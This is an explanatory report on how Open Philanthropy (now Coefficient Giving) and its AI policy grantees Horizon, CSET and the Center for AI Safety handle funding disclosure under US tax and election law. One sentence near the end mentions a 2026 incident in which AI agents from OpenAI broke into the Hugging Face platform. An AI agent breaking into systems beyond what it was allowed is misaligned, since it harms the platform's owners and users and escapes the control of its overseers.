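# How Open Philanthropy and its grantees defend their funding transparency on AI policy

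## The funder, the groups it supports, and what US law makes them disclose

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco. It is the largest philanthropic source of money for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some of that money pays for policy research in Washington and fellowships that place people in government offices. Critics, whose complaints reached a wide audience through a 2023 Politico report, argue that lawmakers and the public often cannot see who funds the advice they get. The funder and its grantees reply that the grants are public. Both sides can be right, partly because "public" has several meanings here and partly because US law requires very different amounts of disclosure depending on which legal entity pays.

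### Where the money comes from

The organization grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm that could consider any cause, and it worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz made a fortune co-founding Facebook and later co-founded the software company Asana. The partners renamed the joint effort the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it left GiveWell on June 1, 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the two organizations used different criteria for choosing grants, and that Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants might harm GiveWell's reputation for uncontroversial work. But Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board, according to GiveWell (2017), and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief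 executive, helps govern Coefficient Giving.

When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 and now advised several major donors, after once working mainly with one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given a little over $300 million, mostly for global health. The money for the AI grants therefore presumably still comes very largely from Moskovitz and Tuna.

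### Who decides and who pays

When it split from GiveWell, Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form, rather than a private foundation. A foundation would have brought a tax deduction for running costs, but it would also have restricted the time staff could spend on investments in companies, grants to advocacy groups and perhaps, one day, political contributions. Karnofsky valued that freedom more than the deduction. He said openly that the LLC would stop filing the tax forms that nonprofits file, while the nonprofits that actually paid the grants would continue to file theirs. He also promised continued openness, including write-ups of many grants, though the LLC form did not legally require it.

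The LLC remains at the centre today, with more bodies around it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate and recommend grants typically work at Coefficient Giving LLC, and most researchers work at a nonprofit called Coefficient Giving Research. Neither makes grants. The payers include:

- the Good Ventures Foundation;
- Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code;
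- the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a "social welfare" group under section 501(c)(4), the category that leaves an organization free to lobby without limit;
- donor-advised funds, which are accounts at other charities.

Tuna chairs the boards of the LLC and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz sits on both. So the couple behind the main foundation also help govern the company that advises it.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the fixed order in which a grant passes through these bodies. An investigator at the LLC studies a possible grantee, senior staff give conditional approval, and the LLC then sends a formal recommendation to a payer. The payer may be Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving Advisors, or an outside charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. The payer does its own legal checks and can refuse the grant. More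 than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for a cancellation or delay.

The LLC decides on grants but generally does not pay them, and it files no nonprofit return, so a search of US tax filings for its grants will find almost nothing. The grants appear under the payer's name. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's structure page described Good Ventures as one of the most common payers and said the foundation had no employees of its own. The current page still includes Good Ventures but no longer describes any payer as common. The wording matters because outsiders can learn far more from a foundation's return than from any other payer's.

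### Three grantees

Three recipients of this money recur in the dispute.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington nonprofit that recruits people with technical knowledge and funds fellowships for them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was its main early funder.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI, computer chips and biotechnology for policymakers. It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

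The Center for AI Safety is a research nonprofit in San Francisco. It drew wide attention in 2023 with a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy has given the center several million dollars. The center also has a sister advocacy group organized under section 501(c)(4).

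### What each legal form must disclose

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sets most of the relevant disclosure rules. Tax-exempt organizations file a version of Form 990 each year and must make it available for public inspection for three years. Under the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, an organization may withhold its contributors' names and addresses unless it is a private foundation. Neither Horizon nor the Center for AI Safety therefore has a general duty to publish a list of its donors.

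Good Ventures is a private foundation, a charity typically funded by one family or company. It files Form 990-PF and must disclose its major donors as well as its grantees. The IRS's *2025 Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026) require a list of every grant paid during the year and every grant approved for later payment, each with a purpose. The IRS will not accept "grant" or "contribution" as a purpose, though "for fellowships" is enough. The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the tax year ends, and a foundation that requests an extension automatically gets six more months.

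Public charities file the ordinary Form 990 on the same timetable. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), a charity lists each US organization to which it gave more than $5,000 in the year, with the amount and purpose. For grants to individuals, it reports the kind of help, the number of recipients and the total amount, but no names, so a charity can support a class of fellows without naming any of them on its return. Under the Treasury regulation that CustomsMobile reprints, the public can inspect the amounts of gifts to a charity, unless an amount would itself identify the donor.

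CSET is a centre within Georgetown University, not a separate charity, so a payer's tax return would list Georgetown as the recipient. Only the entry for the grant's purpose could show that the money was for CSET.

A 501(c)(4) group also files Form 990 and lists the organizations it funds, and it too may keep its donors' names from the public. It may also keep them from the IRS. Nonprofit Issues' *Your Legal Questions Answered* notes that, among filers of these returns, the IRS now asks only charities and private foundations for the schedule that lists donors.

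A second agency, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), oversees the disclosure of election spending. The FEC explains that a group that is not a political committee must report what it spends on calling for a candidate's election or defeat once the total passes $250. Donors' names have been harder to get. Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* describes a 501(c)(4), Crossroads GPS, that reported more than $6 million of such spending on an Ohio contest without naming any donors, because the FEC's rule covered only people who had given for a specific advertisement. A federal appeals court struck down that part of the rule in August 2020, and Alliance for Justice's *Are you a 501(c)(4) making Independent Expenditures?* warned advocacy groups to expect wider disclosure. But policy papers and campaigns for bills, which make up most of what an AI policy group produces, are not election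 spending, so the ruling does not help readers learn who paid for them.

Donor-advised funds are the least transparent. The donor pays money into an account at a charity, known as the sponsor, and takes the tax deduction immediately. According to the IRS, the sponsor then has legal control of the money, and the donor may only advise on where it goes. Sponsors almost always follow that advice. The sponsor lists the groups it has paid on its Form 990, but gives only one total for each group across all its accounts. It doesn't have to disclose which account the money came from or whose account it was.

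In *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) asked whether donors use this opacity on purpose. They used the electronic returns of US public charities for 2020 to 2022 to identify politically engaged ones, chiefly those that spent more than 1% of their budget on lobbying or had affiliates active in election campaigns. Sponsors of donor-advised funds supported these charities at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other givers. Sponsors that got more of their revenue from private foundations also gave more of it to politically engaged charities. A foundation has to publish its grantees, but when it pays into a donor-advised fund, it lists only the sponsor. Flannery and Mittendorf suspect that some foundation donors take this route to avoid disclosure.

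The pattern is suggestive, but it is a correlation across sponsors and cannot show why any one funder uses them. Coefficient Giving says a network of different payers lets it support foreign charities, individuals, companies and projects that involve lobbying. That reason is plausible, but outsiders face the same gap in disclosure whatever the motive.

Super PACs are political committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but cannot contribute to the candidates themselves. FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* says a committee must register within ten days of passing $1,000 in contributions or spending. It must then name every individual who gives more than $200 in a year, with their address, employer and occupation. FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)* requires these committees to report quarterly or monthly during the election year,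 with extra reports around the vote. However, Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that a committee reports whoever gave it the money, who might not be the original source.

### One gift by five routes

Suppose a donor wants to support a hypothetical AI policy group with $1 million, and the money moves on January 15, 2026. In the last row, the donor gives to a hypothetical super PAC instead. Every nonprofit in the example uses the calendar year as its fiscal year.

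| Route | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | The donor behind the foundation, the group, the $1 million and a short purpose | The reasoning behind the grant | May 17, 2027, or mid-November 2027 with an extension |
| Public charity | The charity paid the group $1 million, and for what | Who gave the charity the money | The same |
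| 501(c)(4) group | The same as for a public charity | The donor, possibly from the IRS as well | The same |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor paid the group, as a total for the year | The donor, the account and, if other accounts also gave, the size of this gift | The same |
| Super PAC | The donor's name, address, employer and occupation, with the date and amount | Any earlier source, if the named donor only passed the money on | April 15, 2026 for a quarterly filer |

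By early December 2026, the law would have required disclosure of only the super PAC's donor. The other four payments could legally remain undisclosed until May 2027, sixteen months after they were made, or until that November, by which time the group might have spent all the money. Super PACs have the worst reputation of the five, but here their disclosure is the fastest and among the most complete.

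Super PACs can disclose gifts weeks or months after receiving them. A super PAC could leave a gift of October 20, 2026 out of its reports until December 3, a month after the election. The FEC's *Year-End Report notice for PACs and parties (2026)* sets out a half-yearly schedule for 2027, when there is no general election for Congress, so a gift made that January can go undisclosed until the end of July.

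Money can also pass through more than one of these routes. If a foundation pays $1 million into a donor-advised fund and the fund's sponsor then pays the policy group, the foundation's return lists the first payment and the sponsor's return lists the second, but neither return links the two. When Coefficient Giving recommends an AI grant and a sponsor pays it, the connection becomes public only if the funder or the grantee chooses to publish it. Coefficient Giving does this for many grants in an online database.

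### Three questions inside one dispute

People who argue about this funder tend to conflate three separate questions: whether the funding is on record, whether anyone mentions it in context, and whether the funder influences the work.

Funding is on record if a determined person could find it in a tax return or a database. Stating it in context is a stricter standard, which requires the funder's name to appear where people encounter the work, whether in the report, the newspaper article, the testimony to Congress, or the arrangement that places a fellow in a senator's office. For example, an aide might read a briefing paper on chip exports from an unfamiliar think tank whose grant for the work has been in a public database for two years. Unless the paper mentions the grant, the aide would have to suspect a connection before looking for one, and a busy aide will not look. Pointing out that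 the grant is in the database therefore doesn't answer the complaint that the paper failed to mention it.

Whether a group discloses its funder is separate from whether the funder influences its work. A think tank can print its funder's name on the cover and still write what the funder hoped to read, and having a secret donor doesn't make a group's conclusions dishonest. Grantees who say that nobody tells them what to write are claiming independence, and they may well be right, but a funder can also shape research by choosing whom to pay and for what.

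Coefficient Giving's account of its process suggests that its leverage lies mainly in approving and renewing grants. By default it asks grantees for no formal written reports, and for most grants an investigator checks in about every six months. Before approval, internal discussion occasionally leads to substantial changes in a proposal, such as a narrower focus or money for a new hire. When a grant runs out, the funder investigates again before deciding whether to renew it. This is ordinary practice for a foundation and no sign of improper pressure, but a group that gets most of its budget from one source has reason to think about renewal without prompting from the funder. To test whether this influences grantees, an outsider would want grant agreements, rejected proposals, and examples of grantees that kept their funding after taking a position the funder disliked, none of which US law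 requires anyone to publish.

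## What the funder publishes about its grants, and what it leaves out

Coefficient Giving publishes a grants database, which the law does not require. It writes the database's rules itself and has rewritten them several times since 2016.

### How a grant reaches the database

According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of Coefficient Giving's funds keeps its own grant database. Staff typically add an entry within a few months of making a grant, though they sometimes wait for the grantee to announce it first. Entries usually appear much sooner than the tax returns, which can come out more than a year after a payment. One entry can cover several similar grants.

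A basic entry gives the recipient, amount, date and focus area. Until mid-2025 most grants also had a page with a short summary, and Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes how staff produced these pages. The communications team drafted a description of the grant and the reasons for it. The grant investigator then approved the text, sometimes after edits, and could send it to the grantee to check. Grantees could ask the funder to hold the page until they had a press release or website ready, and backlogs sometimes caused further delay.

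Grantees now usually see the text before publication only if they ask. In its FAQ for institutional grantees, Coefficient Giving says that by default it posts basic information about all grants, including their broad purpose and its reasons for funding them. But it has stopped publishing grant pages, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless new database entries include some of the explanation the pages used to give.

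The FAQ also covers crediting the funder in published papers. Grantees may follow the norms of their field, but if they would rather leave the funder out, "that's fine too." This may simply be modesty, since the funder also says it wants no special recognition, but it could make a one-line acknowledgement a condition of its grants.

### How the rules changed

In its early years, Open Philanthropy published detailed write-ups of most grants, often including its reservations, and argued that philanthropy could do more good by "becoming more transparent." Even then, it sometimes wrote very little, either to save staff time or because a grantee was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy wanted to share.

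In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy's staff would no longer write in detail about every grant. He also said the organization would use the word "transparency" less, because it suggested that the funder would explain everything. He preferred "openness" and "information sharing."

Most of his reasons concerned time and effort. The case for a grant increasingly depended on specialist knowledge and long private conversations. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts that only outlined why AI risk deserved philanthropic money. The general public rarely offered useful criticism, and the funder relied on people who already knew the subject. Program officers had also stopped using one document for both internal approval and publication, so a public write-up now meant extra work for other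 staff.

These are good reasons to write less about each grant, but they don't justify leaving a grant off the list, since recording a recipient and an amount takes very little time. Karnofsky agreed that grants without a write-up should generally still appear in the database. In his account, publication was mainly meant to help other people, especially philanthropists, learn from the funder's thinking. He did not discuss readers who want to know who is paying for the policy advice they receive. A database can still share lessons if it omits a few grants, but someone checking a think tank's funding may need one of the missing entries.

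In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individuals who received grants, though it kept publishing the amount and focus area. It also removed names from some older pages. The privacy case for this is obvious, particularly for students and people early in their careers. But if someone with an individual grant later testifies before Congress or joins a federal agency, a search for their name may not find the grant.

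The last large change came in mid-2025, when the funder stopped producing grant pages. The old summaries remain online.

### Grants the funder keeps off the list

The 2016 post allowed staff to withhold even the basic facts of a grant if they might reveal tactics on a contested issue, lead to serious misinterpretation or expose the funder to harassment. Karnofsky expected such cases to be rare. He wrote that the funder would delay publication "until and unless" it had decided how to talk about the grant, which meant it could end up never publishing those facts.

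Open Philanthropy later said it published "almost all" of its grants, with exceptions for safety, impact and privacy. Some grantees lived under governments with a history of targeting people who run charitable projects. The impact exception covered grantees working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information to prepare. Other grantees asked for privacy.

Coefficient Giving's current wording is "the vast majority," which is a little weaker than "almost all." But its exceptions are narrower than those of 2016. They cover risks to a grantee's safety or privacy and cases where publicity would make its work "significantly less effective," especially in sensitive political or legal settings. They no longer include the risk that people will misunderstand the funder.

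The safety exception is easy to defend, because a hostile government could use a public list to find a charity worker. The argument about political opponents is weaker but has some merit. If a coalition is preparing a campaign for a bill, opponents who hear of a large grant could learn where it plans to campaign and how well funded it will be. Companies and advocacy groups keep such plans private.

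But this reason applies only until the bill passes or fails. After that, opponents have no campaign left to prepare for, and the funder could publish the grant. The argument supports a delay of a year or two, but neither of the later policies commits the funder to eventually publishing the grants it withholds. Withholding a grant also hides it from the lawmakers the grantee hopes to persuade, not just from opponents.

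This exception is also most likely to affect the grants that critics care about, since a grant for work on AI legislation could easily need it and one for malaria nets rarely will. The funder can therefore publish the vast majority of its grants and still leave a significant gap in what it discloses about AI policy.

Neither version of the policy gives the number of unpublished grants or their total value. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, an AI-compiled profile, lists 493 grants worth $357.5 million from the foundation's 2024 return. If the funder withheld 5% of that many grants, and they were of average size, about 25 grants worth $18 million would be missing. The 5% is hypothetical, and the true share could be far lower. If the funder published an annual count of unpublished grants by focus area, readers would know the true share, and opponents would learn almost nothing about any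 grantee's plans.

### Checking the database against tax returns

Outsiders can partly check the database against Good Ventures' public tax returns, which must list all the foundation's grants, including any that the database omits. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* collects the filings from 2013 to 2024. A researcher could match each payment to a database entry by recipient, amount and date, then investigate any payments without a match.

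Some payments with no matching entry in the database would have innocent explanations. The foundation's fiscal year runs from July to June, according to Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2022, and the database may group several grants into one entry. Open Philanthropy's staff have also sometimes advised Good Ventures on gifts outside their own focus areas, which Karnofsky said did not belong in the database. An unmatched payment is therefore only a lead, but one to an AI policy group would be a good reason to ask, since the funder plainly covers that field.

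The check works only for grants that Good Ventures pays, not for those that go through donor-advised funds. Matching the lists would therefore give, at best, a minimum number of unpublished grants.

A young policy group with one dominant backer could have good reason to prefer grants from a donor-advised fund, even though outsiders can learn the least about them. To keep its status as a public charity, a US nonprofit may need to show the IRS that enough of its money comes from the public. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that grants from its donor-advised funds count toward this test, while grants from Good Ventures or the Coefficient Giving Action Fund do not.

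Readers can't easily confirm that the database includes every grant from the Action Fund, the funder's 501(c)(4) arm, though these grants are especially likely to involve lobbying. Coefficient Giving's FAQ names the Action Fund among the usual payers and says that basic information about all grants goes online by default, which suggests that the fund's grants appear in the database too, subject to the same exceptions. But the publishing policy does not mention the Action Fund, and the four basic facts in an entry do not include the payer.

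Siviq's *Cari Tuna* shows that the Action Fund files its tax return separately from Good Ventures, and that its 2024 return still bears the name Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The return has to list the organizations the fund supported. Comparing that list with the database would show whether the database omits the Action Fund's grants more often than the foundation's, which would be a fair test of the exception for political work.

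### What applicants could not see

A list of grants also cannot show what the donors refuse to fund. This came up in late 2024 in an online discussion within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, posted in *lukeprog's quick takes* to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the funder's work on AI.

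Muehlhauser wrote that outsiders usually guess wrongly about why Open Philanthropy turned something down. Besides Good Ventures, its largest partner, Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money to work on catastrophic risks. Its grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes pushed for nearly opposite policies. He said most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding had gone to training people and basic research, and less to advocacy for particular measures.

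A commenter noticed that when Muehlhauser discussed conservative policy work, he mentioned recommending it to "several funders" but did not name Good Ventures. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had earlier told his organization it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and that the foundation funded plenty of work with Republicans, including through Horizon's fellows.

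The commenter argued that when one donor dominates a field, people need to know the limits on what it will support, because they rely partly on that to decide whether to change jobs or start an organization. The commenter did not object to the foundation having preferences. Muehlhauser thought the limits should not much affect anyone's plans, because other donors had millions of dollars available for conservative work and strong proposals were scarcer than money.

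Another commenter disagreed, saying Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for his own team, but he had already said that the other funders declined most of his organization's recommendations. Even if he was right about the shortage of proposals, applicants couldn't judge that until they knew about the limit, which became clear only because someone asked.

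Applicants have made a similar complaint about the short write-ups. Critics in the movement wanted more than a paragraph on grants worth millions of dollars, and one suggested publishing parts of the original applications, which would take almost no extra work. A defender replied that detailed analyses would attract endless nitpicking and use up staff time. That is a fair objection to publishing long internal memos, but a few sentences on what the donors will not pay for would take very little effort.

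### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz was one of the earliest investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that critics accuse the AI safety movement of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment. The grants database records only outgoing money, so it does not show what the donors own.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The most reliable account of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in the company is a New York Times report from that day, which Jacobine excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The report puts the stake's value at billions of dollars but gives no exact figure. Moskovitz had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the couple, said they moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so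 that they would not personally profit from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit.

Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing," and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. His call for a slowdown is some evidence against a financial motive, since slowing down could reduce the value of the stake. The transfer also counters the charge that the couple stand to get richer from AI regulation, but the nonprofit still has an interest in the share price, because it will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

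The critic Bass (2026) named the nonprofit as Good Ventures in a social media thread calling for a congressional investigation. He claimed that its Anthropic shares had grown in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion by September 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial profile, also gives $500 million for the original transfer but does not name the recipient. The $7.7 billion figure is Bass's own allegation. If the foundation's other assets are still close to the $7.94 billion it reported for 2024, a stake of that size would be about half of its total assets.

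Levine's refusal to name the nonprofit matters because disclosure rules depend on what kind of organization received the shares. A private foundation must disclose its major donors, so if Good Ventures received the shares in early 2025 and kept its June year-end, readers should be able to find the gift on a return that was due by May 2026 at the latest. If the shares went to a public charity or a 501(c)(4) group, the public may never learn who gave them.

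Bass also argued that METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, is on Anthropic's payroll because its funders depend on the stock. That does not follow, since a grant from a foundation that owns shares is not a payment from the company. His narrower point, that many safety groups depend on donors whose wealth is tied to AI companies, is reasonable. People inside the field share the concern. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn were heavily exposed to AI, and asked how safety groups would fare if the companies' valuations collapsed.

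Muehlhauser had acknowledged a related problem in 2024, when he wrote that some organizations may prefer donors without ties to AI companies. A commenter in the same discussion recalled that the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. But Muehlhauser also pointed out that several grantees regularly criticize the leading companies and that some propose rules nearly all of those companies oppose.

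The stake matters most when a grantee judges a particular company. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, investigated a 2026 incident in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The stake may not have affected Redwood's findings at all, but readers would reasonably want to know about it, and a database entry for the grant would show only the funder's link to Redwood, not its stake in Anthropic.

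### A map that both sides can use

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has tried to add up the money behind the whole movement. Fortune (2025) reported that in an earlier version of her work she counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. She called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI.

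Her October 2026 map puts the total at $2.879 billion and attributes about 71% of it, or roughly $2 billion, to this funder. The total nearly tripled in a year, but giving may not have grown as much, because a wider search or a broader definition would also raise the total.

The category is very broad. Fortune noted that the earlier map included hundreds of separate entities, from university labs to nonprofits and blogs. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told the magazine that the movement was far from the single machine Sacks described. A university grant to study how AI models work internally has little in common with a campaign for a bill, though both may count as spending on existential risk. If the new map is as broad as the old one, its total is a poor measure of how much money reaches Washington.

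The 71% still matters. Critics can fairly say that a field with hundreds of organizations depends heavily on one funder, and the groups' separate names and websites can hide that from a casual reader. Coefficient Giving can fairly answer that nobody could add up its grants so precisely if it had kept them secret. But an outsider can count only the grants that someone has disclosed, so the funder's measured share leaves out any that it has withheld and nobody else has traced to it.

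## How Horizon, CSET and the Center for AI Safety answer questions about their funding

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which focused mainly on Horizon. Horizon was then paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three lieutenants on AI legislation to then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such fellows.

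Some of the offices played down the fellows' role. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said the fellow there had little to do with AI policy. But Open Philanthropy's web page had said fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation."

### Two objections to the Horizon fellowships

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly separate foundation to place foreign policy experts in Congress. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from."

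Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should stay away from issues where their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Disclosure alone would not satisfy him, because a fellow who named the funder at every meeting would still have a conflict of interest.

Stretton worried about Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Muehlhauser held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Stretton exaggerated when he said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress," since a philanthropist with ties to the industry, not the companies themselves, was paying. But the ties were closer than most people would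 expect of a charitable funder.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller rivals an advantage. Several experts told Politico they expected the opposite. Levine was defending the independence of the funder's motives, which does not answer Skaggs's request for disclosure.

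### What Horizon said, and what it left unanswered

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, also mostly argued that the fellowship was independent. He said it did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the program.

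Both men said much less about the money. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million. He said the number was "in flux" while fellows and their hosts decided whether to extend the fellowships, though he could still have given the total so far. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what portion of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

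An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document complicates the claim about screening. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks," but added that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By the time of Politico's report, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this language. An invitation worded like that will mostly attract people who already agree with the funder about what is important, though someone interested in catastrophic risks can still conclude that people exaggerate them.

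Zwetsloot gave a fuller defence a month later, in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about ten weeks. Fellows and host organizations then talk, and Horizon pays for a placement only if both sides want it. Horizon's fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

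Horizon's policy should stop a donor from getting a particular clause into a bill. It is less useful against a donor who wants Congress to take a whole subject more seriously, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy hoped its AI policy grants would achieve. Horizon can follow the policy fully and still serve that aim.

### Who paid for Horizon

Disclosure was good for the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy's page for its 2022 grant of $2,869,940 named all 15 fellows and their hosts. Five worked in government, including one in Heinrich's office and one on a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The program was still called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, so the fellows' job title included the funder's name. Skaggs's charge of masking is hard to apply to this group but more plausible for later ones, because a Senate aide can't tell from Horizon's name who pays.

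Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, shows about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024.

| Payer | Year | Amount | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | 2023 | $11,837,990 | General support |
| National Philanthropic Trust | 2024 | $7,527,232 | Health |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2022 | $6,451,344 | Education |
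| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $3,398,603 | Recipient's exempt purpose |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | 2022 | $100,000 | Project support |
| Six other payers | 2023–2024 | $759,741 | Various |

Good Ventures and the Action Fund account for about 40% of Horizon's recorded funding. Another 59% came from sponsors of donor-advised funds, whose filings do not name the original donors. Coefficient Giving lists two of these sponsors, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, among the charities that pay grants on its recommendation. If it recommended those two sponsors' payments to Horizon, its share of the recorded funding would be about 86%, or more than 98% if it recommended all the sponsors' payments.

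A range of 40% to 98% is too wide to be much use. Matching the payments to entries in the funder's database might narrow it, but Horizon could remove the uncertainty by publishing the actual percentage. The tax returns also list the purposes of the payments as "health" or "education," where someone searching for AI policy spending would be unlikely to look.

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. He said Open Philanthropy's launch grants had given Horizon some runway, but Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. The newspaper named two other supporters, the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Amado gave $25,000 over two years. Lonsdale is not among the payers on Grantable's list, perhaps because its gift went through a donor-advised fund.

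Horizon did find other funders, as Zwetsloot said it would. But funders outside Open Philanthropy's structure, excluding sponsors of donor-advised funds, gave only about $455,000 in total, or 1.5%. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, and Good Ventures' 2023 payment would have covered more than four years at that rate. Any real diversification by 2024 must be in the sponsors' payments, where outsiders can't see it.

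### CSET's grants and its donor page

CSET made both a disclosure claim and an independence claim to Politico. Its spokesperson, Tessa Baker, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor and said the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations.

The record of grants to CSET is unusually complete, though the figures do not quite match. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the $55 million launch grant of January 2019. Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $38.92 million more that August. The three grants total $101.92 million.

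CSET, however, announced the 2021 money as a $42 million increase that took its total funding above $100 million. The $42 million is nearly $5 million less than the two 2021 grants combined and about $3 million more than the August grant alone. CSET may have counted part of the January grant in an earlier round. The number of rounds is also unclear, since The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, called the $42 million the third, while CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told the paper it was the second. The gap of nearly $5 million is under 5% of CSET's total funding, and both Open Philanthropy and CSET published their figures, so it looks more like loose accounting in a press release than concealment.

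CSET's *Funding Policy* lists donors by the size of their gifts. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, $10 million or more. The list shows that it is the biggest donor, but not that it has given about ten times the band's minimum. Assuming the bands cover all giving since 2019 and each "Anonymous" entry is one donor, Open Philanthropy's share could be as low as 13% based on the donor page alone, if every other donor gave the most its band allows. Under the same assumptions about the bands and anonymous donors, the $101.92 million in Open Philanthropy's own records puts its share between about 61% and 93%.

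The defence that the grants are public works well in this case. In only a few minutes, a reader can learn far more from the funder's records than from the think tank's own website.

CSET's donor list also includes Google.org, which gave between $1 million and $10 million, and Apple, Microsoft, Scale AI and Nvidia, which gave smaller sums. These gifts make CSET a little less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but they create their own conflicts of interest, since CSET studies AI and computer chips, which these companies build. The list's two anonymous entries are in the lower bands and, if each is a single donor, total at most about $215,000.

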